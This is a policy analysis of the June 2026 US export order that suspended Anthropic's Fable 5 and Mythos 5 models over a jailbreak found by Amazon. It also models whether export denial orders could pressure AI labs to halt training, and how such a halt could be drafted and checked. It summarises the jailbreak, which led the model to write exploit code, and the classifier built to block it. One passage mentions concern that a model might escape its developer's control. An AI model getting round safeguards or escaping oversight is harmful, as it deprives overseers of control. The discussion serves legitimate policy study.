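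The June order began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way to get round the model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

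On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

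In a letter seen by Bloomberg and Reuters, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models (Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, so Lutnick seems to have named a risk without giving evidence for it.

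Anthropic turned down a request in the afternoon but obeyed an order that evening. The order's terms were milder than the request's because they did not apply to American users. But the order was legally binding, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone.

### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Senior officials described the controls as a last resort. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and another official blamed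 the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic called the matter "a misunderstanding". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

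The public evidence on the seriousness of the jailbreak mostly favours Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write an equivalent demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Neither source is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, but the administration has published no evidence of its own.

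Officials asked Anthropic to pull the models, and it didn't. The two sides disagree less about that refusal than about whether a company should take down a product used by hundreds of millions of people on 90 minutes' notice without being told why.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. On the night of the letter, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by fixing Fable 5. The news site Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish why they thought so, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

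### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. They met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* said this helped reduce the friction.

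On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. His letter, which Axios saw and reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, also cleared the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

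By then Anthropic had changed Fable 5 and made several promises:

- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.
- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. Officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
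- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on cyber threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams to work on government research priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power, for government tests.
- With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

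The classifier is the clearest change, because anyone can test it. The other promises build partly on existing work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years, but they also cover models that do not exist yet. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In that letter, Commerce reserves the right to consider reimposing the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

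That threat works a little like a suspended denial order, although BIS never charged Anthropic with a violation and there was no formal settlement. Anthropic can export the models as long as it keeps its promises. An official could in principle attach other conditions to a withdrawal in the same way.

The government also compromised. During the talks, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say is impossible with today's models, but they settled for a fix for one bypass technique. Anthropic never accepted that Fable 5 had been unsafe, and it says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

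Both sides had reasons to end the standoff quickly. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of the government switching off the company's models again, could have hindered that sale. The government was also under pressure. More than 150 security experts had signed a letter asking it to lift the restrictions, and foreign politicians were asking whether they could rely on American AI.

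It is hard to know how much the concessions mattered. If officials mainly wanted time to strengthen the government's defences, they might have lifted the controls at about the same time anyway.

### What stopped and what continued

| Activity | 12–26 June | 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using Fable 5 | Stopped everywhere | Still stopped |
| Partners using Mythos 5 | Stopped | Allowed for the organisations on Lutnick's list |
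| Anthropic's foreign staff using Mythos 5 | Barred without a licence | Allowed |
| Anthropic's foreign staff using Fable 5 | Barred without a licence | Still barred without a licence |
| Customers using other Claude models | Continued | Continued |
| Anthropic's work on safeguards | Continued | Continued |
| Training new models | Not restricted by the letter; effect unknown | Not restricted by the letter; effect unknown |

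Anthropic lost its best products but kept selling its other models. The letter did not bar its American employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 internally. There is no public account of whether they did, though some presumably needed access to Fable 5 to test the new classifier.

Axios reports that the order affected Anthropic immediately because many foreign-born workers needed its models for their jobs. Green-card holders should have been exempt. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which retells New York Times reporting, describes employees who were unsure why the government had acted and what to tell clients. One asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" These accounts do not mention Anthropic taking foreign researchers off other projects.

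No public source reports whether Anthropic's training slowed. Judging by the published extracts, Lutnick's letter covered only two finished models, so Anthropic could keep training their successors, and its foreign researchers could take part. The work might still have slowed if those researchers had been relying on Fable 5 to write code. Senior staff were also busy in Washington.

The next release gives only a rough clue about whether the order delayed training. On 9 August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, posted part of the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic had released another model within six weeks of restoring access. Anthropic says in those instructions that the June events came after the model's training-data cutoff, which means it had probably started work on Opus 5 before the letter arrived. A long halt to training is therefore unlikely,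 but a delay of a week or two would not show in the public record.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick, asking him to answer twelve questions by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

The four members asked Lutnick to confirm their understanding that Commerce had relied on a rule about exports for foreign military intelligence and on its power under ECRA to control emerging technologies. They noted that ECRA requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control, and asked whether Commerce had done either. They also asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had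 received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the letter. Finally, they asked who would decide whether to lift the controls, and by what criteria.

Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, answered some of the questions at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that Commerce's AI testing centre, not BIS, does such evaluations. No interagency review took place, and Kessler said the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter.

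Kessler only partly answered the members' question. He contrasted the letter with an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review, but the members had asked about the procedure for emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's case was. Rozenshtein found the legal authority "plausible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because customers used the models remotely and partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. No court ruled on the order, because Anthropic complied and Commerce then withdrew it.

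### Critics and defenders

Many critics thought the government had some power to act but had used it badly. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about national security. One reason to suspect hostility was that the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" months earlier. It did so after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is challenging that designation in court. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

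Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* criticizes the order more sympathetically. It says Commerce had issued "is informed" letters before, but never one that covered every foreign national in the world. Yet if the government won't write broader safety rules, Commerce may have no alternative to private orders like this one, which leave other companies unsure what is expected of them.

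Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are a blunt tool for models that people use remotely. Reddie also warns that if regulators insist on perfect safeguards, there may be no useful frontier models.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government. That has not happened with Anthropic, which promised, under pressure, to share more. The damage abroad may be harder to repair. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. If foreign customers switched to other suppliers for this reason, the next export order would also be less of a threat.

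The order's defenders could point to its effect on other companies. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request, apparently without receiving a letter of its own. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the July hearing that AI companies had learned BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the President's June executive order. That executive order calls for developers to voluntarily share new models with the government before release. In October, Pentagon official Emil Michael said export controls could rein in AI laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

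### From releasing models to training them

Michael has a point about releases. By restricting two models for 18 days, Commerce got a change to Fable 5's safeguards and a say in how Anthropic releases future models. But this doesn't show that Commerce could get the company to stop training.

In June, the restriction itself achieved most of what officials wanted. They aimed to keep the models away from foreign users, who had lost access by 10 p.m., before Anthropic had conceded anything. A denial order would not directly stop a training run in Texas, so an official who wanted to stop one would have to wait for the company to give in.

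Anthropic also gave up fairly little. Before the launch it had doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it already supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases. The classifier took less than three weeks. If the government had demanded a halt to training instead, Anthropic would have had to give up its next model while OpenAI and Google continued with theirs.

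The pressure in June was also unusual in that Anthropic lost American customers for Fable 5 only because it couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. If it learns to check nationality, a similar letter would do it much less harm. A denial order would be broader, but the company could still serve American customers if it could identify them.

The letter also did not give BIS grounds for a denial order. Anthropic complied within five hours, though it thought the government was wrong, so BIS had no obvious violation to charge.

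## Whether the losses would be large enough to stop training

A company under a denial order that cares only about money will stop training when that looks cheaper than doing without its foreign business.

### The condition for giving in

The company should count only the losses that stopping would spare it. If BIS would take a month to lift the order after a halt, the company loses that month's foreign sales either way. It therefore gives in if

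*D* × (*T* − *t*) + *L* > *H*

where

- *D* is what the order costs the company per day
- *T* is the number of days it expects the order to last if it keeps training
- *t* is the number of days it expects the order to last if it stops
- *L* is any lasting damage that stopping would avoid, such as customers who never come back
- *H* is the cost of halting training.

The weakest part of the official's threat is the difference between *T* and *t*. Training in Texas gives BIS no ground for renewing a temporary order. If the company thinks the order will lapse after 180 days whether or not it stops training, *T* and *t* are equal and it gains nothing by stopping. The official therefore has to persuade the company that stopping would bring early relief.

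The calculations below assume that relief would be immediate, so *t* is zero, and initially exclude lasting damage. They also assume the worst case for the company, in which the order stops all foreign sales, including remote use of hosted models.

### Reported and assumed figures

Anthropic is the easiest company to study because it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a newswire item on the prospectus. That share may understate its dependence on foreign use, since an American customer may have programmers in Bangalore.

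*Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports the company's finances up to 30 September from the amended filing and estimates that its annualized sales had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

Less is public about OpenAI. Its 2025 accounts leaked to the press, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises them. There seems to be no public breakdown of its revenue by country, but Sacra says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least about two thirds of those users must be abroad. The foreign share of revenue is probably lower, because many users pay nothing.

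| Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Reported |
| Anthropic's annual rate of sales, end of October 2026 | $80 billion | Estimated |
| Foreign share of Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | About one third | Reported |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments | $131.9 billion | Reported |
| Anthropic's contracted computing payments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion | Reported |
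| OpenAI's revenue and costs, 2025 | $13.1 billion and $34 billion | Reported from leaked accounts |
| Overseas share of either company's computing power | Unknown | No public figure found |
| Example company's revenue | $50 billion a year, half of it foreign | Assumed |
| Example company's computing power | 60% serves users, 40% trains models | Assumed |

Whether the losses would be large enough to stop training depends heavily on how much of a company's computing is overseas, and information on this is lacking. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, names Anthropic's main suppliers but does not say which countries the chips are in. OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for large sites in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, so the overseas share of its computing may be growing.

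### Half a year without foreign customers

The example company earns $25 billion a year abroad, or about $68 million a day. Over 180 days it would lose about $12.3 billion.

If the company cannot tell foreign users from American ones, it may have to shut out everybody, as Anthropic did in June. If it needs 30 days to build a system for checking nationality, it loses all its revenue for those 30 days ($4.1 billion) and its foreign revenue for the remaining 150 ($10.3 billion), a total of $14.4 billion. If it never builds the system, it loses all its revenue for the full 180 days, or $24.7 billion. Building the system in advance would save it at least $2.1 billion.

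For Anthropic, a third of $80 billion a year is $13.2 billion over 180 days. Foreign sales would presumably also have grown. Sacra puts the annual rate at $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. At that pace, the lost growth abroad would add roughly $2.5 billion, bringing the total to about $15.7 billion.

Anthropic would save little if it lost customers. It would avoid some sales fees, which 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, puts at about 16 cents per dollar sold through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. But it owes much of its computing bill whether or not anyone uses its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

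$15.7 billion is only about 12 per cent of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. The company could cover the losses from a first temporary denial order and probably from a renewal.

A much longer order would exhaust Anthropic's cash after roughly two years, assuming its American revenue stays at about $53 billion a year and its costs other than computing stay at about $31 billion a year (four times the July to September figure). It would be short by about $47 billion in the first year, when $69.8 billion of computing payments are due. Its contracts then require an average of about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, so the shortfall in the second year would be about $93 billion.

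That estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes no American growth and no new investment. Most of the shortfall also comes from the contracts rather than the order. Anthropic signed the contracts expecting to grow, and told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for them. A long order would hurt most by making that growth harder.

### The cost of a halt

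The cost of halting is harder to estimate, because it depends on sales of a model that does not exist yet.

Anthropic's growth can be used to estimate roughly what it would lose by halting training. Its annual rate of sales rose by $15 billion in three months. If a six-month halt delayed all such growth by six months, the annual rate would be $30 billion lower than otherwise, and Anthropic would lose about that much every year until it caught up. That yearly loss is almost twice the $15.7 billion it would lose under a 180-day order.

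But some growth comes from new customers for existing models. If only half of the growth depends on new models, the halt costs about $15 billion a year, which is close to the cost of the order. The company would face a hard choice if it expected to catch up within a year, and would keep training if it expected to stay behind for longer.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models becoming weaker relative to its rivals'. Seasonal demand may also have contributed, and Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The slowdown still suggests that customers notice when a laboratory's models fall behind. Many of them can also leave at short notice.

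The $15.7 billion loss is 1.6 per cent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, so a halt to training that reduced the company's value by 2 per cent would cost its owners more than the order would. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. If Anthropic's executives believe this, they would expect a halt to reduce the company's value by far more than 2 per cent.

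Shareholders would find it hard to overrule Anthropic's leaders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust run by people with no financial stake will be able to elect most of the board. Anthropic is also legally required to weigh the public benefit against its owners' financial interests. Its leaders could therefore refuse a demand that investors wanted them to accept, or accept a halt that lost money if they agreed that the next model was dangerous.

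### Computing power freed for training

Losing foreign customers also frees the chips that served them, and the company can use those chips for training, which the official would not want.

In the example, 60 per cent of the company's computing power serves users, half of them foreign. The order frees the 30 per cent that served foreign users, so the share available for training rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If 20 per cent of the company's computing power is overseas and the company loses it, 50 per cent of the original total is still available for training.

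| Use of computing power (points out of 100) | Before the order | No capacity overseas | 20 points overseas | 60 points overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American users | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Foreign users | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 40 | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The company ends up with more computing power for training if its foreign users were taking up more capacity than it loses overseas. In this example, it breaks even if it loses 30 points of capacity overseas.

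The 60/40 split may not suit every company. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives its total computing bill in the headline. On those figures, serving customers took only about 27 per cent of the total. (Kahn also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for computing for research, which is more than the total and so presumably includes other costs.)

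If a third of Anthropic's use is foreign, the order would free about 9 percentage points of its computing power, raising the share left for training and other research from 73 to 82 per cent. But if Anthropic had 20 points of its computing power overseas, that share would fall to 62 per cent. The extra computing power would therefore benefit Anthropic much less than the example company.

The effect could be larger for OpenAI. A company with hundreds of millions of nonpaying foreign users would free a lot of chips by cutting them off and lose little revenue, although it would also lose people who might have paid later.

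Chips that serve users are not always good for training, because a large training run needs many chips with very fast connections between them, while a company can serve users from smaller groups of chips in many places. Anthropic has an advantage here because it has spent years building software that moves work between types of chip and between cloud providers, as Forlini reports.

The company may not need to convert the chips. AI systems now do part of the research that goes into new models, so chips that used to answer foreign customers' questions could run AI systems that do research instead, which is much the same task. For an official worried about AI systems improving themselves, the order might make the problem worse.

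The freed chips help most at the beginning, because spending on computing is rising so fast that the company would soon have had more chips anyway. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If capacity also grew fourfold a year, the company could replace a lost fifth in about two months. But foreign customers help pay for that growth, so while a six-month order might speed up the current training run, a three-year order could leave the company unable to afford the next one.

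### A start-up, Google and a company with large sites abroad

A start-up might have $2 billion of annual revenue, half of it foreign, $8 billion of annual costs and $4 billion in the bank. A 180-day order would cost it only about $500 million in sales. But without new investment it would be nearly out of money by the time the order expired, and few investors would put billions into a company whose order might be renewed for another six months.

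The order would therefore put pressure on the start-up mainly through its investors. An AI company can depend heavily on investors' money. OpenAI's 2025 costs were more than two and a half times its revenue, according to its leaked accounts. Investors might insist that the start-up stop training, but they are paying for the next model, so a halt could scare them away too. The start-up would be more likely to accept a short halt with a fixed end date, or to sell itself to a larger company.

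Google has far more to lose. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, roughly half of it from outside the United States. Losing that half for 180 days would cost about $86 billion in revenue. Google would probably give up several months of training to avoid that loss, if it believed the threat.

The losses might not be large enough to stop training, because an order broad enough to force Google to stop would be very hard to keep in place. An order with the standard terms would bar Google from using servers it had shipped from the United States to its foreign data centres, which could cut off search and email for people in dozens of countries. Allied governments would complain at once, and the official's superiors might well cancel the order within days. BIS could write a narrower order that covered only AI products, but if those brought in $20 billion a year,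 half of it foreign, Google would lose about $5 billion over 180 days, which it could easily afford.

A company with large sites abroad is the most exposed. If 60 per cent of its chips are overseas and the order bars it from using them, it may have only 10 per cent of its original total left for training after serving its American customers. That is a quarter of the chips it had for training before, and may be too few to finish the run on time. The company could divert chips from American customers to training, but it would then lose domestic revenue as well.

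Otherwise, the company would have to rent replacement computing capacity in the United States. Anthropic has shown that this is possible but expensive. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed its lower profit margin in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing. A company that had to replace most of its capacity in a few weeks would probably pay even more, if it could find enough chips.

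Of the three companies, an official would have the best chance of forcing this one to stop.

### Orders against every American laboratory

Much of the cost of a halt comes from losing customers to rivals that keep training. An official could try to remove that cost by seeking orders against all the leading American companies, though BIS would need evidence of an imminent violation by each.

Suppose a halt would cost a company $10 billion in delayed sales, plus $30 billion in customers lost to rivals if the rivals keep training. A denial order against that company alone would cost it $12.3 billion. If its rivals keep training, the company refuses to stop, because a halt would cost it $40 billion. If every rival is certain to stop, a halt would cost it only $10 billion, less than the order would.

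But an order only gives each rival the same choice of whether to stop training. A company that thinks the others will refuse to stop should refuse too. Even if it thinks the others will stop, it might do better by continuing alone and taking their customers. In this example, it would refuse if being the only one still training were worth more than $2.3 billion to it. Each company would want some assurance that the others had stopped.

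Anthropic might be especially responsive to a collective halt. Its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures, including how it allocates computing power, to shift if there were coordination on pacing the frontier.

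Foreign customers would also have fewer alternatives if BIS issued orders against every American laboratory. If BIS cut off only Anthropic, its customers in Paris could move to OpenAI the same day, and some would stay there. If it cut off every American laboratory, those customers would have to use foreign models or wait. American companies might then recover more of their customers once the orders ended, which would make it easier for each company to keep training despite the losses.

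Some customers would not come back, because foreign companies can run large open-weight models themselves, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Chinese laboratories could also keep training during the halt, so an American company that stopped would still lose some ground to them.

### How long the company expects the order to last

An order that lasted only 18 days, like the June restrictions on Anthropic, would cost the example company about $1.2 billion, and the company would be very unlikely to stop a training run to avoid that. If it thought the order was equally likely to last 30 days or 180, its expected loss would be $7.2 billion. If it expected the order to last a full term and then have an even chance of renewal each time it was due to expire, the expected loss would be about $24.7 billion.

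The company's past losses should not affect its decision, because stopping would not bring the money back. If it expects no renewal, it can save $12.3 billion by stopping on the first day of a 180-day order, half that by day 90, and less than $700 million by day 170. The financial pressure to stop therefore falls during each term, even as total losses rise.

Lasting damage partly offsets this. A customer in Paris might wait two weeks for the service to return, but after three months it has probably signed a contract with someone else. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that measures like the June restrictions could recur and could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of the outcome. The damage would be greatest if customers came to see interruptions as a normal risk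 of buying from the company. However, stopping training would not bring back customers who had left for good.

An official who wanted a halt would therefore have the most leverage just before signing the order, when the company could still avoid all the losses. After that, the official's best opportunity would come shortly before each renewal.

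## Writing a demand to halt training and checking that it is kept

If the official offers to hold off on signing the denial order as long as the AI company stops training, the company's lawyers will ask exactly what it has to stop. "Training" covers both a run of several months that creates a new model and an afternoon spent teaching an old model to refuse a dangerous request. BIS has no definition to offer because it does not regulate training.

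### What the company would have to stop

A ban on all training would be the easiest to write, but it would stop the company from making its existing models safer. Anthropic got Fable 5 back online partly by training a new classifier, which a total ban would have forbidden.

The official could instead limit the amount of computation used in training. A starting point is the July 2026 text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 50,000 of them would take about 58 days to reach the limit.

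The bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. If the company stops a run at 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model is over the limit. Without that rule, the company could stop every run just short of the limit and call the remaining training an update.

But the rule would cause trouble for models that are already over the limit, because even a small safety fix would count as training a frontier model. The official could avoid this by limiting how much training any one model receives after a set date. The demand might read:

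> From 1 March until 28 August 2027, neither the company nor anyone working for it will give any model more than 3 × 10^24 operations of training, in any country, without the Assistant Secretary's written consent.

That is as much computation as 50,000 H100s can do in a little under two days, enough for repairs but far too little to train a new frontier model. The words "any model" prevent the company from continuing to train an old model under a new name. The words "in any country" prevent it from moving the run to Norway, which would otherwise be easy because the official has just agreed not to cut off its overseas chips.

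The company could still spend six months testing ideas on small models and start a better large run on 29 August. A cap on all its research computing would prevent that, but it would also delay safety research.

With a fixed end date, both sides know when the halt is over. However, the model may be just as dangerous on 29 August, so an official might prefer a halt that lasts until the company passes a safety test. BIS has no such test, and the FRONTIER Act's standard, that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, is too vague to use as a pass mark. Nobody can test a model that the company has not been allowed to train, so the test would also have to cover something that already exists, such as the security of the company's weights.

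The best choice is probably a fixed end date, with earlier release if the company passes a test agreed in advance. A test without an end date could leave the company waiting indefinitely for relief, with little reason to stop training.

### Where to put the promise

BIS could put the halt in four kinds of document.

| Document | If the company resumes training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement order that forbids training | BIS can seek a fine, and prosecutors can bring charges if the breach was wilful | The ban may exceed BIS's powers |
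| Condition on a suspended denial order | BIS can activate the denial order | The company loses its exports but can keep training |
| Condition on an export licence | BIS can revoke the licence and seek a fine | The company must need a licence |
| Informal commitment | BIS can send another "is informed" letter | Breaking the promise is not in itself a violation |

The difference between the settlement order and the suspended denial order depends on their wording. If the order says that the company "shall not train", training breaches an order issued under ECRA, and a wilful breach is a crime under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. If the order says only that the denial stays suspended while the company does not train, resuming training ends the suspension but does not necessarily break the law.

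The threat of prison for executives would matter more than the fine. The maximum fine would probably be the fixed $374,474 per violation, because a training run in Texas is not a transaction with a price. Even if BIS counted each day of a 180-day run as a separate violation, the total would be about $67 million, or half a day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

An order that forbids training would also be the easiest to challenge. ECRA lets BIS "compromise and settle" export violation cases and does not list the terms BIS may ask for, but a company's consent does not normally give an agency powers that Congress withheld. A condition on a suspended denial is safer for BIS because the penalty for breaking it is the loss of export privileges, which BIS clearly can take away.

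If a company needs a licence for its foreign engineers to work on restricted weights, BIS could make the licence conditional on the company training nothing above the limit. But licence conditions usually govern what happens to the exported item, and the company could refuse the licence, reassign the engineers and keep training above the limit.

The informal commitment is the quickest option, and the one Commerce used with Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of Lutnick's letter of 30 June, points out that the terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. Commerce set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal if it did. An official might like that freedom, but a company asked to give up a training run would want to know what counted as a breach, and would have little reason to stop if Commerce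 could reimpose the controls anyway.

### The link to exports

BIS would have to explain in whichever document it chose how a training run in Texas relates to exports. The explanation would depend on why BIS wanted the halt.

BIS would have its strongest case for halting a training run if foreign engineers worked on it, because giving them new weights as the run went on would be a series of new deemed exports. But that would justify only keeping those engineers away from the run, not halting it.

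BIS could also argue that the company's security was too weak to keep a foreign government from stealing the finished weights. Theft is not an export by the company in the ordinary sense, but export controls are meant to keep advanced technology out of foreign hands. This argument would support a halt that lasted until the company passed a security test. The company would reply that it could improve its security while the run continued, since the finished weights would not exist yet. That reply is only partly convincing, because companies save copies of the weights throughout a run, and those copies could be stolen.

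There is no real link if the official worries that the model would be dangerous in the company's own hands, for example by escaping its control or speeding up AI research. This is the most likely reason to want a halt. An official who presented it as a concern about theft would be relying on a pretext, and the company's lawyers would look for emails that proved it.

### Checking that training has stopped

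An inspector checking the company's promise would have something physical to inspect, unlike an official trying to police foreign use of a hosted model. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as numbered goods in a warehouse that someone can visit. A large training run has such a chokepoint because it occupies thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity.

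Electricity use and chip counts alone would not show that training had stopped, because the same chips also serve customers. Inspectors would also need records of which job each chip was running. They could compare those records with power use and the company's saved copies of its weights, and question engineers about any gaps.

A strict limit on the size of training runs leaves less room for dangerous training but is much harder to check. Suppose the company has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, which gives it 90 million chip-days over 180 days. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 3 per cent of the total, so inspectors could rule one out by accounting for 98 per cent of the company's computing. A run at the sample demand's limit of 3 × 10^24 operations needs only 0.1 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.9 per cent to rule one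 out.

Section 4820(a) of the U.S. Code gives BIS several powers that might help:

- It can demand and inspect "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to ECRA.
- It can subpoena documents and make people testify under oath.
- It can inspect and seize items that are subject to export controls.
- It can inspect before granting a licence and check goods after they have been shipped.

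If the company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply after a hearing, and can punish continued refusal as contempt.

The wording seems broad enough to cover training logs, but BIS has these powers only "in order to enforce" the export statute. A neighbouring provision of the U.S. Code similarly lets it require information "necessary to carry out" the statute. Courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the inquiry is within its authority and the documents are reasonably relevant. Logs showing which foreign engineers opened the weights would easily meet that test, as would records of chips the company had sent abroad. Logs showing only how many operations an entirely American team ran in Texas might not, because they would contain no information about an export.

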